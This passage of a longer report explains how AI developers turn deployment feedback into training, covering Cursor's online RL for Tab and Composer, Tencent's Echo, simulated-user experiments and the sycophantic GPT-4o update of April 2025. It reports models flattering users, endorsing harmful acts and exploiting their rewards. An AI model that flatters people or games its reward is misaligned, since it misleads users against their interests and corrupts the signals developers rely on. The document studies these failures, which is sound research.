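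Usage can also understate what a model can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The median turn in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand ran for more than 40 minutes. The comparison is loose, since METR's estimate refers to a person's working time and the agent works faster. Anthropic still concludes that people give models less independence than the models could handle. Developers need tests to discover abilities that users haven't tried.

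Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it cannot reliably do so when other companies build agents on its API, the interface through which their software uses the model. It may see one request to search a contract and another to draft a letter without knowing that they belong to the same job, let alone whether a lawyer approved the result.

### Engineers placed with customers

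Developers can fill some of that gap by sending their own engineers, known in the industry as forward deployed engineers, to work with customers. These engineers help a customer choose a problem, build a system around the model and get it into daily use, so they can see the whole job and talk to the people who judge the work.

OpenAI's job advertisement *Forward Deployed Engineer* says that these engineers' success depends on adoption, measurable effects on customers' work and "eval-driven feedback that changes product and model roadmaps". For a related job working with customers who get early access to new models, OpenAI asks for people who can turn the customers' experience into feedback for researchers and help inform launch decisions. ZenML's *Forward-Deployed Engineering for Enterprise LLM Adoption* describes the most direct link to training, in which OpenAI's engineers work closely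 with the post-training teams on hard problems in fields such as semiconductors and life sciences.

In another ZenML case study, experts at the customer helped these engineers label a set of test cases before they began building. The engineers also recorded sequences of 20 or more actions that a human engineer would take, and tested the agent against them. Engineers can bring back benchmarks like this from deployment, and these can show which step went wrong as well as whether the final answer was right. They can also be too strict, because an agent might reach a correct result by a route that the expert didn't take.

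The main purpose of these teams is commercial. Liang (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers*, describes all three companies hiring for the role as they turn towards business customers. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*, reports that OpenAI's deployment business made its second acquisition in about two months. Anthropic formed a company called Ode with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Ode's engineering team at roughly 160 people and describes plans to find customers well beyond the investors' own companies. Because Ode is a separate firm, Anthropic's researchers will learn from its work only if Ode shares the lessons and its customers allow it.

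OpenAI's advertisements describe how feedback is supposed to reach researchers, but they are not evidence that it has improved a model. The customers are also far from typical. According to ZenML, OpenAI's team grew from two engineers to 52 during 2025 and chose problems worth between tens of millions and a few billion dollars, so it is unlikely to work with small businesses that want help with routine tasks such as writing appointment letters.

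### A developer's own staff

A developer's most accessible professional users are its own employees. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers therefore encounter Claude's faults all day, and they can report them to the people who train it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), an internal study, found that by August, the agents employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour that employees worked.

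Some employees have moved from using the model to testing it. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a team at Anthropic that wrote short text for the company's website. In the spring, the team began using AI to write this text, and its members moved on to writing evaluations and prompts for Claude. People who know from experience what makes a good greeting or button label may write better tests of such work than engineers would.

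Employees can check only some of what their agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all of it. In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond. When people are this short of time, a fall in reported faults may only mean that they are reading less.

Records of the code itself offer a partial check. A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), notes that engineers deleted or reverted code by agents at about the same rate as code by people. As with the software company that doubled its pull requests, this doesn't prove that the code will be easy to maintain. The summary adds that engineers' decisions about when to start using agents weren't random, which complicates comparing those who had started with those who hadn't.

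Anthropic's staff are also unlike most users. In a survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that they were in a privileged position and had early access to the latest tools. Respondents preferred to give Claude tasks whose results they could check easily, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. Their high success rates therefore come partly from choosing suitable tasks. In the 2026 study, one employee described constant pressure to use Claude for everything, so continued use at Anthropic doesn't necessarily mean people like the results.

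*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% of Anthropic's staff said a task suited to AI took them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. The staff may be better at using Claude or have more suitable work, but they may also overestimate how much time they save, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

### How far professional users represent others

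Experts leave developers better evidence of a model's faults than novices do. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, when a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. An expert might have told the model that it was using the wrong version of a library, which gives the developer something to fix, but a novice who gives up leaves no such explanation. Novices may therefore have the least influence on the next version of the model, even though they get the least help from the current one.

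Users are also unevenly distributed by occupation and gender. The June 2026 Economic Index linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. About 30% worked in computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. Even after the researchers adjusted for occupation, the women tended to work back and forth with Claude more and hand over whole tasks less often than the men. A developer that learned mainly from this group could make Claude better at completing tasks alone without noticing that it had become worse at working back and forth with users.

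A developer can reduce the imbalance by weighting each group's results. The average success rate is

s = Σ w_g · s_g

where s_g is the success rate in group g and w_g is the weight the developer gives that group. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model succeeds on 90% of tasks for people in computing jobs and 60% for everyone else. With the survey's mix of users, the average is 69%, but with the mix in the US workforce it is about 61%. If the next version does five points better for the computing group only, the first average rises by 1.5 points and the second by just 0.2.

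The right weights depend on what the developer wants to know. A company that sells mainly to programmers may reasonably give them most of the weight, while one that hopes to serve hospitals and schools should not. Weighting works only for groups the developer has enough data about. It can't recover the experience of a nurse who tried the model once, got a useless answer and never came back, so the developer would have to find some such users and watch them work.

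## How usage is turned into training

To turn evidence from users into training, a developer can have people study the model's failures, write new tests and training data, and retrain the model over weeks or months. A faster route is to have software score live interactions and use the scores to update the model's weights directly, sometimes within hours.

### The slow route

The slow route starts with collecting failures. If users of a coding model complain that it deletes their comments, for example, the developer gathers examples, groups them with similar complaints and looks for a common cause. Staff then write tasks that would reveal the fault, train the model on some of them and keep the rest as a test. Tencent broadly followed this route with Hy3, as did OpenAI when ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

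Usage can also shape tests and training tasks more loosely. In one test described in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company takes a real user question, such as one about UFO sightings, and makes two versions of it, one from a user who believes in aliens and one from a user who doesn't. If the model's answers differ a lot, it is probably telling people what they want to hear.

Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2 mainly on simulated work. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company chose a mix of tasks that reflects its users' most common requests and ran the model in a close copy of its editor. The model attempted each task several times, and training favoured the better attempts. Staff watched for unwanted behaviour and added rewards to discourage it. At one stage, for example, the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments.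 Cursor also penalised it for leaving its to-do lists unfinished.

Developers can produce synthetic tasks in large numbers without waiting for users. For Composer 2.5, Cursor had an agent delete a feature from a working project, then trained the model to rebuild it, using the project's tests to check the result. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2.

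The main advantage of the slow route is that people can inspect the evidence before it affects the model. For example, they can discard a complaint about a justified refusal. But they have to guess what users would think of the new model's work, and they may never address minor faults.

### The fast route

In the fast route, the developer tries to maximise the average reward that the model earns on real requests:

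J(θ) = E[r(x, a)], with x ~ D and a ~ π_θ(· | x)

Here x is a request with its context, such as the code a programmer has open, and D is the distribution of requests users send. The policy π_θ(a | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives response a to request x. The reward r(x, a) is a number the developer computes from the user's reaction, and E is the average over requests and responses.

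The developer needs to know how to change θ to raise this average. It can't work that out from the user's reaction alone, because it doesn't know how the user would have reacted to a slightly different response. The policy gradient solves this problem by changing the probabilities of the responses that the model did give:

∇J(θ) = E[r(x, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | x)]

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. So ∇ log π_θ(a | x) is the direction that makes response a more likely. Multiplying it by the reward makes well-received responses more likely and, if the reward is negative, makes badly received ones less likely. In practice the developer averages over N interactions and takes a small step:

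θ_new = θ + η · (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ ∇ log π_θ(aᵢ | xᵢ)

where i numbers the interactions and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The method works only if the model varies its behaviour. A model that always responded in the same way would give the developer nothing to compare.

### Tab and the 25% threshold

Cursor first used the fast route for Tab, its autocomplete model. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of accepted and rejected suggestions to learn from.

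A wrong suggestion interrupts the programmer, so Tab also has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how a reward can teach this. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

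0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, so training makes the model more likely to show it. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15 on average, so the model learns to show nothing. Cursor doesn't need to supply p to the model. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's length and for jumps to other parts of the code.

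Cursor chose to change Tab itself rather than train a second model to hide its weaker suggestions, because Tab already had a much richer representation of the code than a separate filter would. GitHub's Copilot reportedly had such a filter in 2022, which used 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both changes are relative, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and almost all of the gain came from showing fewer unwanted ones. For example, if programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. That makes Tab less annoying, but it doesn't show that Tab got better at writing code.

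Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of value. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many of the accepted characters stay in the code. The definition of a rejection is a choice too. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open reconstruction of Cursor's method. It counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds, so the model learns that the suggestion was bad even if the programmer was only distracted.

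### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer carries out whole coding tasks, so its users' reactions are more varied than a keypress. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains Composer on these reactions in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The editor records what programmers do with the current checkpoint's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, converts the reactions into rewards, and calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights. If the adjusted model passes the offline tests, including CursorBench, Cursor releases it as a new checkpoint and repeats the process. Each cycle takes about five hours.

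Cursor works this quickly mainly to keep its data on-policy, which means that the model being trained is the one that produced the data. The policy gradient requires this because it averages over responses that the current model would give. Suppose an old checkpoint explained its changes at length and users complained. Training on those complaints would make the explanations shorter, and after one or two updates they might be about right. But the old complaints would still push towards shorter explanations, and a developer that kept using them could end up with a model that explained nothing. Fresh data would show that users had stopped complaining. Tab's cycle is shorter still, at one and a half to two hours.

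Each update also needs a lot of data, because users' reactions are noisy, even with a reward as simple as Tab's. If programmers accept a certain kind of suggestion 30% of the time, showing it earns 0.05 on average, but each reward is either 0.75 or −0.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.46. Cursor would have to show about 340 such suggestions before the average was two standard errors above zero. Reactions to Composer depend on more things, including the programmer's mood and how clearly they described the task.

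Simulated training has a way of reducing this noise that live training lacks. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that supplied much of the computing infrastructure, explains that a simulated task can be run 16 or even 128 times from the same starting point. The developer can then compare each attempt with the group's average:

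Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i and r̄ is the average reward for the group. An attempt that earns 0.6 when the average is 0.3 was a good one, and training should make it more likely. A live user makes a request once and sees one response. If that response earns 0.6, the developer can't tell whether the model did well on a hard task or badly on an easy one, and has to rely on large numbers to even out the difference.

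Live training also can't build a model from scratch. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, points out in the same interview that people won't use a bad model, so it would get no feedback. Cursor therefore teaches the model to reason and use tools in simulation first. Cassano also calls the live method inefficient at present, because many of Cursor's processors sit idle while the company waits for users to react to the latest checkpoint. Dzhulgakov compares live training to the cherry on top of a cake, though Cassano hopes it will play a much larger role.

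Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test among people who let the editor choose a model for them:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long users wait) | −10.3% |

These are modest improvements. Cursor doesn't give the starting levels, but the latency figure must be a relative change, and the other two probably are as well. If 10% of responses drew a dissatisfied follow-up before, 9.7% would do so afterwards, about three fewer per thousand. Detecting a change that small would take roughly 147,000 responses from each version, by the formula given earlier for comparing two averages. Cursor probably has that many, but it hasn't published the number of users, the margins of error or the length of the test. It also doesn't explain how it identifies dissatisfied messages.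 In the interview, Cassano declined to discuss the reward signal for Composer's main training.

It is also unclear how much the first two results add to the evidence that Composer became more useful. Cursor derives its rewards from signs like these, so the test may show mainly that training increased what it was meant to increase. That is still worth knowing, since Cursor also had to repair rewards that Composer had learned to exploit. Independent evidence would have to come from measures outside the reward, such as whether maintainers approve the code or how often it needs fixing a month later. The shorter wait may also have affected the first two results, because people may be more forgiving of a quick answer.

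Small gains could add up if they continued. At one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor could release more than 30 a week. It hasn't reported how many updates produced the results in the table, or whether later updates added as much as the first ones.

### Grok 4.20's weekly updates

In February 2026, xAI promised that its Grok 4.20 model would improve every week. A weekly cycle is far slower than Cursor's but much faster than the usual several months between models. The company released an update soon afterwards. LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Beta 2 Update Released* lists better instruction-following, fewer hallucinations, cleaner display of scientific notation and more accurate image search among the improvements.

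Later publications reveal little about a weekly process. xAI's *Release Notes* for developers contain one entry for Grok 4.20, a 10 March announcement that the model was available. The system card, published in April, describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals", which is how most developers train their models. It gives safety results for the deployed checkpoint but no weekly results. The next main models in the developer notes are Grok 4.5 in July, Grok 4.6 in August and Grok 4.7 in September.

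This doesn't prove that xAI broke its promise. Companies that build software on a model generally want it to stay the same, so xAI may have updated the version in its own apps without changing the one for developers. xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5* (2026) also confirms that the company trained on data from people's interactions with its models. xAI had acquired Cursor by July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and its *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6* lists anonymised Cursor data among the additions for that model.

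But frequent releases are not evidence of the fast route, because a team could produce the changes in Beta 2 by reading complaints, writing a few hundred training examples and editing the system prompt. To show that Grok 4.20 was learning from its users week by week, xAI would need to publish results for successive checkpoints on the same tests, preferably with A/B comparisons. It has provided less evidence than Cursor's three figures, which are themselves weak evidence.

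### Learning from corrections

A reward scores a model's response but doesn't show what a better one would have been. When a programmer rejects a suggestion and types something else, the AI developer can also train the model on what the programmer typed. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tried this with the autocomplete feature of Tencent's CodeBuddy, using data from programmers at Tencent Cloud.

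When the model makes a suggestion, Echo records the code before and after the cursor, then tracks what appears between them as the programmer works. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, Echo treats whatever is there as the right answer. That may be far more code than a single suggestion should contain, so a second model cuts it down to the next logical piece. Further checks remove faulty code, passwords and personal information. The researchers kept only about one example where the right answer was to suggest nothing for every ten with code, because including more made the model suggest code too rarely.

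The researchers fine-tuned a model with about 7 billion parameters on 50,000 of these examples. That is less than 2% of the product's daily requests, which came from more than 10,000 people averaging 273 each. Over five months, as the researchers improved the process, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model had not just learned the habits of Tencent's own programmers. The internal figures compare different months, however, so changes in the product or its users may have contributed.

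Inside the company, the share of all code that came from the model rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. That is a relative increase of 9%, compared with 39% for acceptance. The difference may be because the model made fewer or shorter suggestions, which is the problem GitHub had found with acceptance rates. GitHub's experience suggests that Dong and colleagues are too optimistic in calling their two measures "un-gamifiable", at least for acceptance. They acknowledge that a programmer's final code may be a quick workaround, which the model would then learn as the right answer.

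Echo combines the two routes. Its training data comes automatically from live use, as in the fast route, but the researchers filter it and retrain the model in separate rounds. Each example also provides more information than a reward would, since the model learns which code the programmer wanted.

### Learning from written feedback

Much of the feedback an agent receives is text, such as an error message or a user's explanation of what went wrong. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Microsoft for learning from such text without any reward. A model attempts a set of tasks, then reads the records of its attempts and writes notes on what it has learned. The researchers then train the model to behave without the notes as it would with them.

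They do this with two copies of the model. The teacher sees the notes and the student doesn't. The student writes a response, and training brings its probabilities for each token closer to the teacher's by reducing

L(θ) = E[(1/T) Σₜ KL(π_θ(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ π_teacher(· | e, x, y₍<ₜ₎))]

Here x is the situation so far, e is the notes, y₍<ₜ₎ is the part of the response the student has already written, and T is the length of the response in tokens. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. The student gets guidance on every token, whereas a reward gives it one number for the whole response. The improved model then goes back to the tasks, writes better notes and trains again.

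The researchers tested the method on two small puzzle games whose rules they hid from the models. In Sokoban, where the player has to push a box onto a target, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 7.5% of puzzles at first and 21.4% after one round. With the raw records instead of the notes, it solved only 7.8%. In Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, a smaller model went from 7.3% to 31.1% with its own notes but only to 22.7% with notes from a larger model. The larger model's advice may have relied on skills that the smaller one lacked, which is another reason to train a model on its own recent experience.

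Both games give immediate, accurate feedback on the result of every move. Users are less reliable, so these experiments show that a model can learn from accurate written feedback, but not how well the method would work with users who are mistaken, vague or polite.

### When a model learns from users and when it decays

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) examined what happens when feedback can be wrong and learning continues for weeks. In 127 simulated runs, a small language model worked through 30 tasks a day. Each night the researcher fine-tuned it on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product a user describes. The model then took a test of 50 shopping tasks that it never trained on, with scores from 0 to 100.

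The first experiment compared different judges over 14 days, with simulated users who reacted plainly to the result:

| How the nightly training examples were chosen | Average test score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| No training | 14.2 |
| By the true outcome | 63.2 |
| By the model's own judgement | 27.0 |
| By the model's own judgement after hearing the user | 23.1 |
| By the user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |

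When the model judged itself, its score reached 55 after a week, but it then lost most of the gain. Kongsilp spent a full year running the version that also used feedback from the user, and its average score ended at 5, well below where it started. A model trained on true outcomes scored 61 at the end of the year.

Kongsilp then had a separate model judge the learner from only the user's request and reaction. Nightly training did not change this judge, so the learner could not influence how it was judged. With more realistic users, though, the judge scored politeness as approval. One user who wanted a pair of shoes and got nothing thanked the model warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave that reaction the top score. Three of the five models in this experiment almost stopped buying anything after learning from one to three such cases on the first night.

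An improved judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. Four of the five models trained with it scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the scores of models trained on true outcomes. But by day 60 all four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at least 90% of their training examples were real successes. Clear approval was rare, so they learned from only about two examples a day. Kongsilp suspects this scarcity contributed to the decline but hasn't shown it, since some models in earlier experiments kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer examples.

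The judge failed in a different way on τ²-bench, where an agent handles customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies. The simulated customers couldn't see the company's database, so they often thanked the agent when it had changed the wrong booking or changed nothing. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the conversations it chose for training were failures. Over 30 days, the larger of the two models went from solving 23% of the test tasks to solving 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, possibly because about three quarters of the successes came from airline tasks and the model got worse at the other tasks.

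Across 97 of the shopping runs, models that had trained on more failures did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Kongsilp notes that this is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces mostly failures to learn from. The first night is a better test, because the models were about equally good then. Seven of the 20 models with a separate judge learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended the two weeks with scores of 3 or less.

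These were very small models with simulated users, and in the shop they mostly learned to complete a purchase rather than keep browsing. They also trained on very few examples each night, so a single bad one could dominate the training. Cursor averages over billions of tokens, which protects it from a few odd reactions, but a large batch only cancels out random errors. If users regularly thank a model for work they can't check, more data will make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. Programmers can at least run their code, which puts Composer in a better position than the customer-service agent.

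### Feedback on long tasks

Most requests to Composer are short, and Cursor usually gets a reaction within an hour. As agents take on longer jobs, users may look at the work only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be rarer but clearer, because the user judges a finished result rather than a single edit. For example, a programmer can try out a finished payment page but may find it hard to judge a half-finished change to one file.

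Longer tasks make it hard to keep the data current. If a job takes eight hours and a new checkpoint comes out every five, the model that started the job is out of date before the user sees the result. Cursor could train on the older data and risk overshooting, or wait longer between updates. Cassano expects to lengthen the cycle. Cursor would then make fewer updates a week and get fewer judgements from each user, although it needs many judgements to overcome the noise.

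The developer must also work out which of the agent's many steps deserve the credit or the blame. With one reward r at the end of a task of T steps, the policy gradient for that task is

r · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | x, hₜ)

where aₜ is the action at step t and hₜ is everything that happened before it. Every step is multiplied by the same r. If an agent chooses an unsuitable database at step 20, does the other 299 steps well and has its work rejected, training makes all 300 steps less likely. The good steps will also appear in successful tasks, so the errors tend to cancel out eventually, but this takes more tasks, and long tasks are exactly where the developer has fewer.

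When Cursor trained Composer 2.5, it tried to make the signal more precise with a method similar to Microsoft's. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, it gets an error message and carries on, and one such mistake among hundreds of steps hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and looks at how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model towards the changed probabilities for that step only, while still using the final reward for the whole task.

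This works when a person or software can tell which step was wrong. A call to a missing tool is easy to find, but an unsuitable database may cause no trouble until the product has thousands of customers. Dong and colleagues, who built Echo, expect the same difficulty with projects that last days or weeks, where a programmer's final code may draw on dozens of earlier suggestions. A user who rejects such a project can often explain what is wrong with it but may not know where the agent first made a mistake.

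## When training on approval produces the wrong behaviour

Training on users' reactions can also go wrong when the users are pleased. Suppose someone asks a model whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. An honest answer, which explains the risks, scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval. A flattering answer, which praises the user's instinct for business, scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If approval has weight w and quality has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are

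honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The totals are equal when w is one third. Above that, the flattering answer has the higher total, and training pushes the model towards sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests.

The flattering answer scores higher only when the weight on approval passes a threshold, so changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose approval starts with a weight of 0.2 and three teams each propose a change that adds 0.05. The honest answer still scores higher after any one or two of these changes. All three together raise the weight to 0.35, and the flattering answer then scores 0.705 to the honest answer's 0.695.

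How much a small lead matters depends on how hard the developer trains. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the trained model gives answer y to request x with probability

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here π_base is the model before this training, r is the reward, and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards over staying close to the original model. If all flattering answers earn one reward and all honest answers another, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(β × the gap between the two rewards). Suppose the model initially flatters 20% of the time. If approval has a weight of one half, the gap is 0.1, and the model ends up flattering about 40% of the time with β at 10 and about 65% with β at 20. A model that almost never flatters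 on a particular question changes much less, because training has few flattering answers to reinforce.

In practice, rewards vary among honest answers and among flattering ones, which makes the effect of training harder to predict. Honest answers can earn more on average and still become less common under strong training if a few flattering answers earn exceptionally high rewards. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, rewards often favoured agreeing with a user's false belief, and these differences in reward shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

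### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and ChatGPT's memory of the user, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI wrote on 2 May 2025 that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

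The company called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The account doesn't include the weights, or results from removing the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed. Employees gave a more definite explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff. They said OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

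The update had done well in most of the tests before launch. OpenAI had narrowed many candidates down to the few that scored best for intelligence and safety, then compared these in A/B tests. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day. The offline evaluations looked good too. But none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and its rival Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

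According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH did too much to prolong conversations and gave too much praise, and they set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In OpenAI's account, testers felt that the model was slightly off but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts say that OpenAI had favourable numbers and released HH despite the concerns because the users who had tried it liked it. The company later called this "the wrong call".

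The release reached all users on Friday 25 April, and complaints began at once. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model.

That version, known as GG, was one of the last couple of updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding, the subjects that benchmarks measure best.

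OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a longer account a few days later, it promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and to let faults in personality, reliability or honesty block a launch.

### What happened in later models

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, directly against sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored the model's answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On stored conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

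The live results are the better evidence, since OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to do well on this kind of score. But they are OpenAI's own preliminary figures and depend on what its graders count as sycophantic.

Some users complained to OpenAI that the new model was colder, and a few felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. GPT-5.1 came out the following month, and many users found it overfamiliar. The public record doesn't show whether the goal affected GPT-5.1's tone, but OpenAI clearly had a commercial reason to make ChatGPT warmer again.

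By September 2026 OpenAI was also testing for emotional dependence. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets a rule that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships, whatever the user's age. Astra scored better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of emotional reliance among under-18s. OpenAI built that test from difficult cases in real use, so the result shows improvement on hard cases but does not measure how common the problem is.

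Other developers' models also still flatter people, especially on personal subjects. Willison quotes a 2026 study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, in which Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic called these two subjects exceptions.

### Preferring worse advice

Mild flattery can win people's approval, so training on approval may not reduce it. Vocal users did object to HH, but HH flattered them about everything. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how people respond when a model takes their side in a personal dispute.

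The researchers first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the community had decided against the author. On average, the models sided with the author 51% of the time. That shows how often the models disagreed with the community in such cases, but not why, because a model that chose at random would have scored about the same. The researchers also gave the models statements about harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature. When the models took a clear position, they endorsed the act 47% of the time, which is harder to attribute to chance.

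Experiments with 2,405 people then measured the effects. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. In two further experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply.

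| Sycophantic reply compared with disapproving reply | Real conflict, live chat | Imagined conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 25% higher | 43% and 62% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10% lower | 21% and 28% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. But people rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chat, they were also 13% more willing to use the model again for similar questions. A developer that A/B tested these two models on ratings and return visits would choose the one that made people less willing to apologise.

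The experiments compared flattery with a model that condemned participants, not with a tactful one that pointed out fair arguments on both sides, so they don't show that people prefer flattery to good advice in general. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version partly because participants often read neutral answers as approval. The live chat also had no independent verdict on who was right, so some participants may have been right to reject the criticism. The imagined conflicts avoid that problem because the Reddit community had found the person who posted at fault. All the participants were in the United States, and the study measured their intentions immediately afterwards, not what they later did.

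Participants often called the sycophantic model objective or fair, and sycophantic replies affected them more when they thought the source was more objective. People who mistake flattery for an impartial opinion have no reason to click thumbs-down.

Return visits have the same weakness as ratings. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, by April 2025 the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of ChatGPT's success at OpenAI. OpenAI says people return to a product because it is useful. But in its month-long trial with MIT, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, a developer would be wrong to count their visits as successes.

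The reporters also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Some kept coming back for hours a day while their condition got worse. These cases can't show how common such crises are, or how many would have happened anyway.

### Experiments with simulated users

Researchers had shown before the GPT-4o episode that training on approval could reward flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites 2023 work by Anthropic, which found that models trained to predict people's preferences often favoured a well-written sycophantic answer over a more accurate one. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what repeated training on users' clicks might do.

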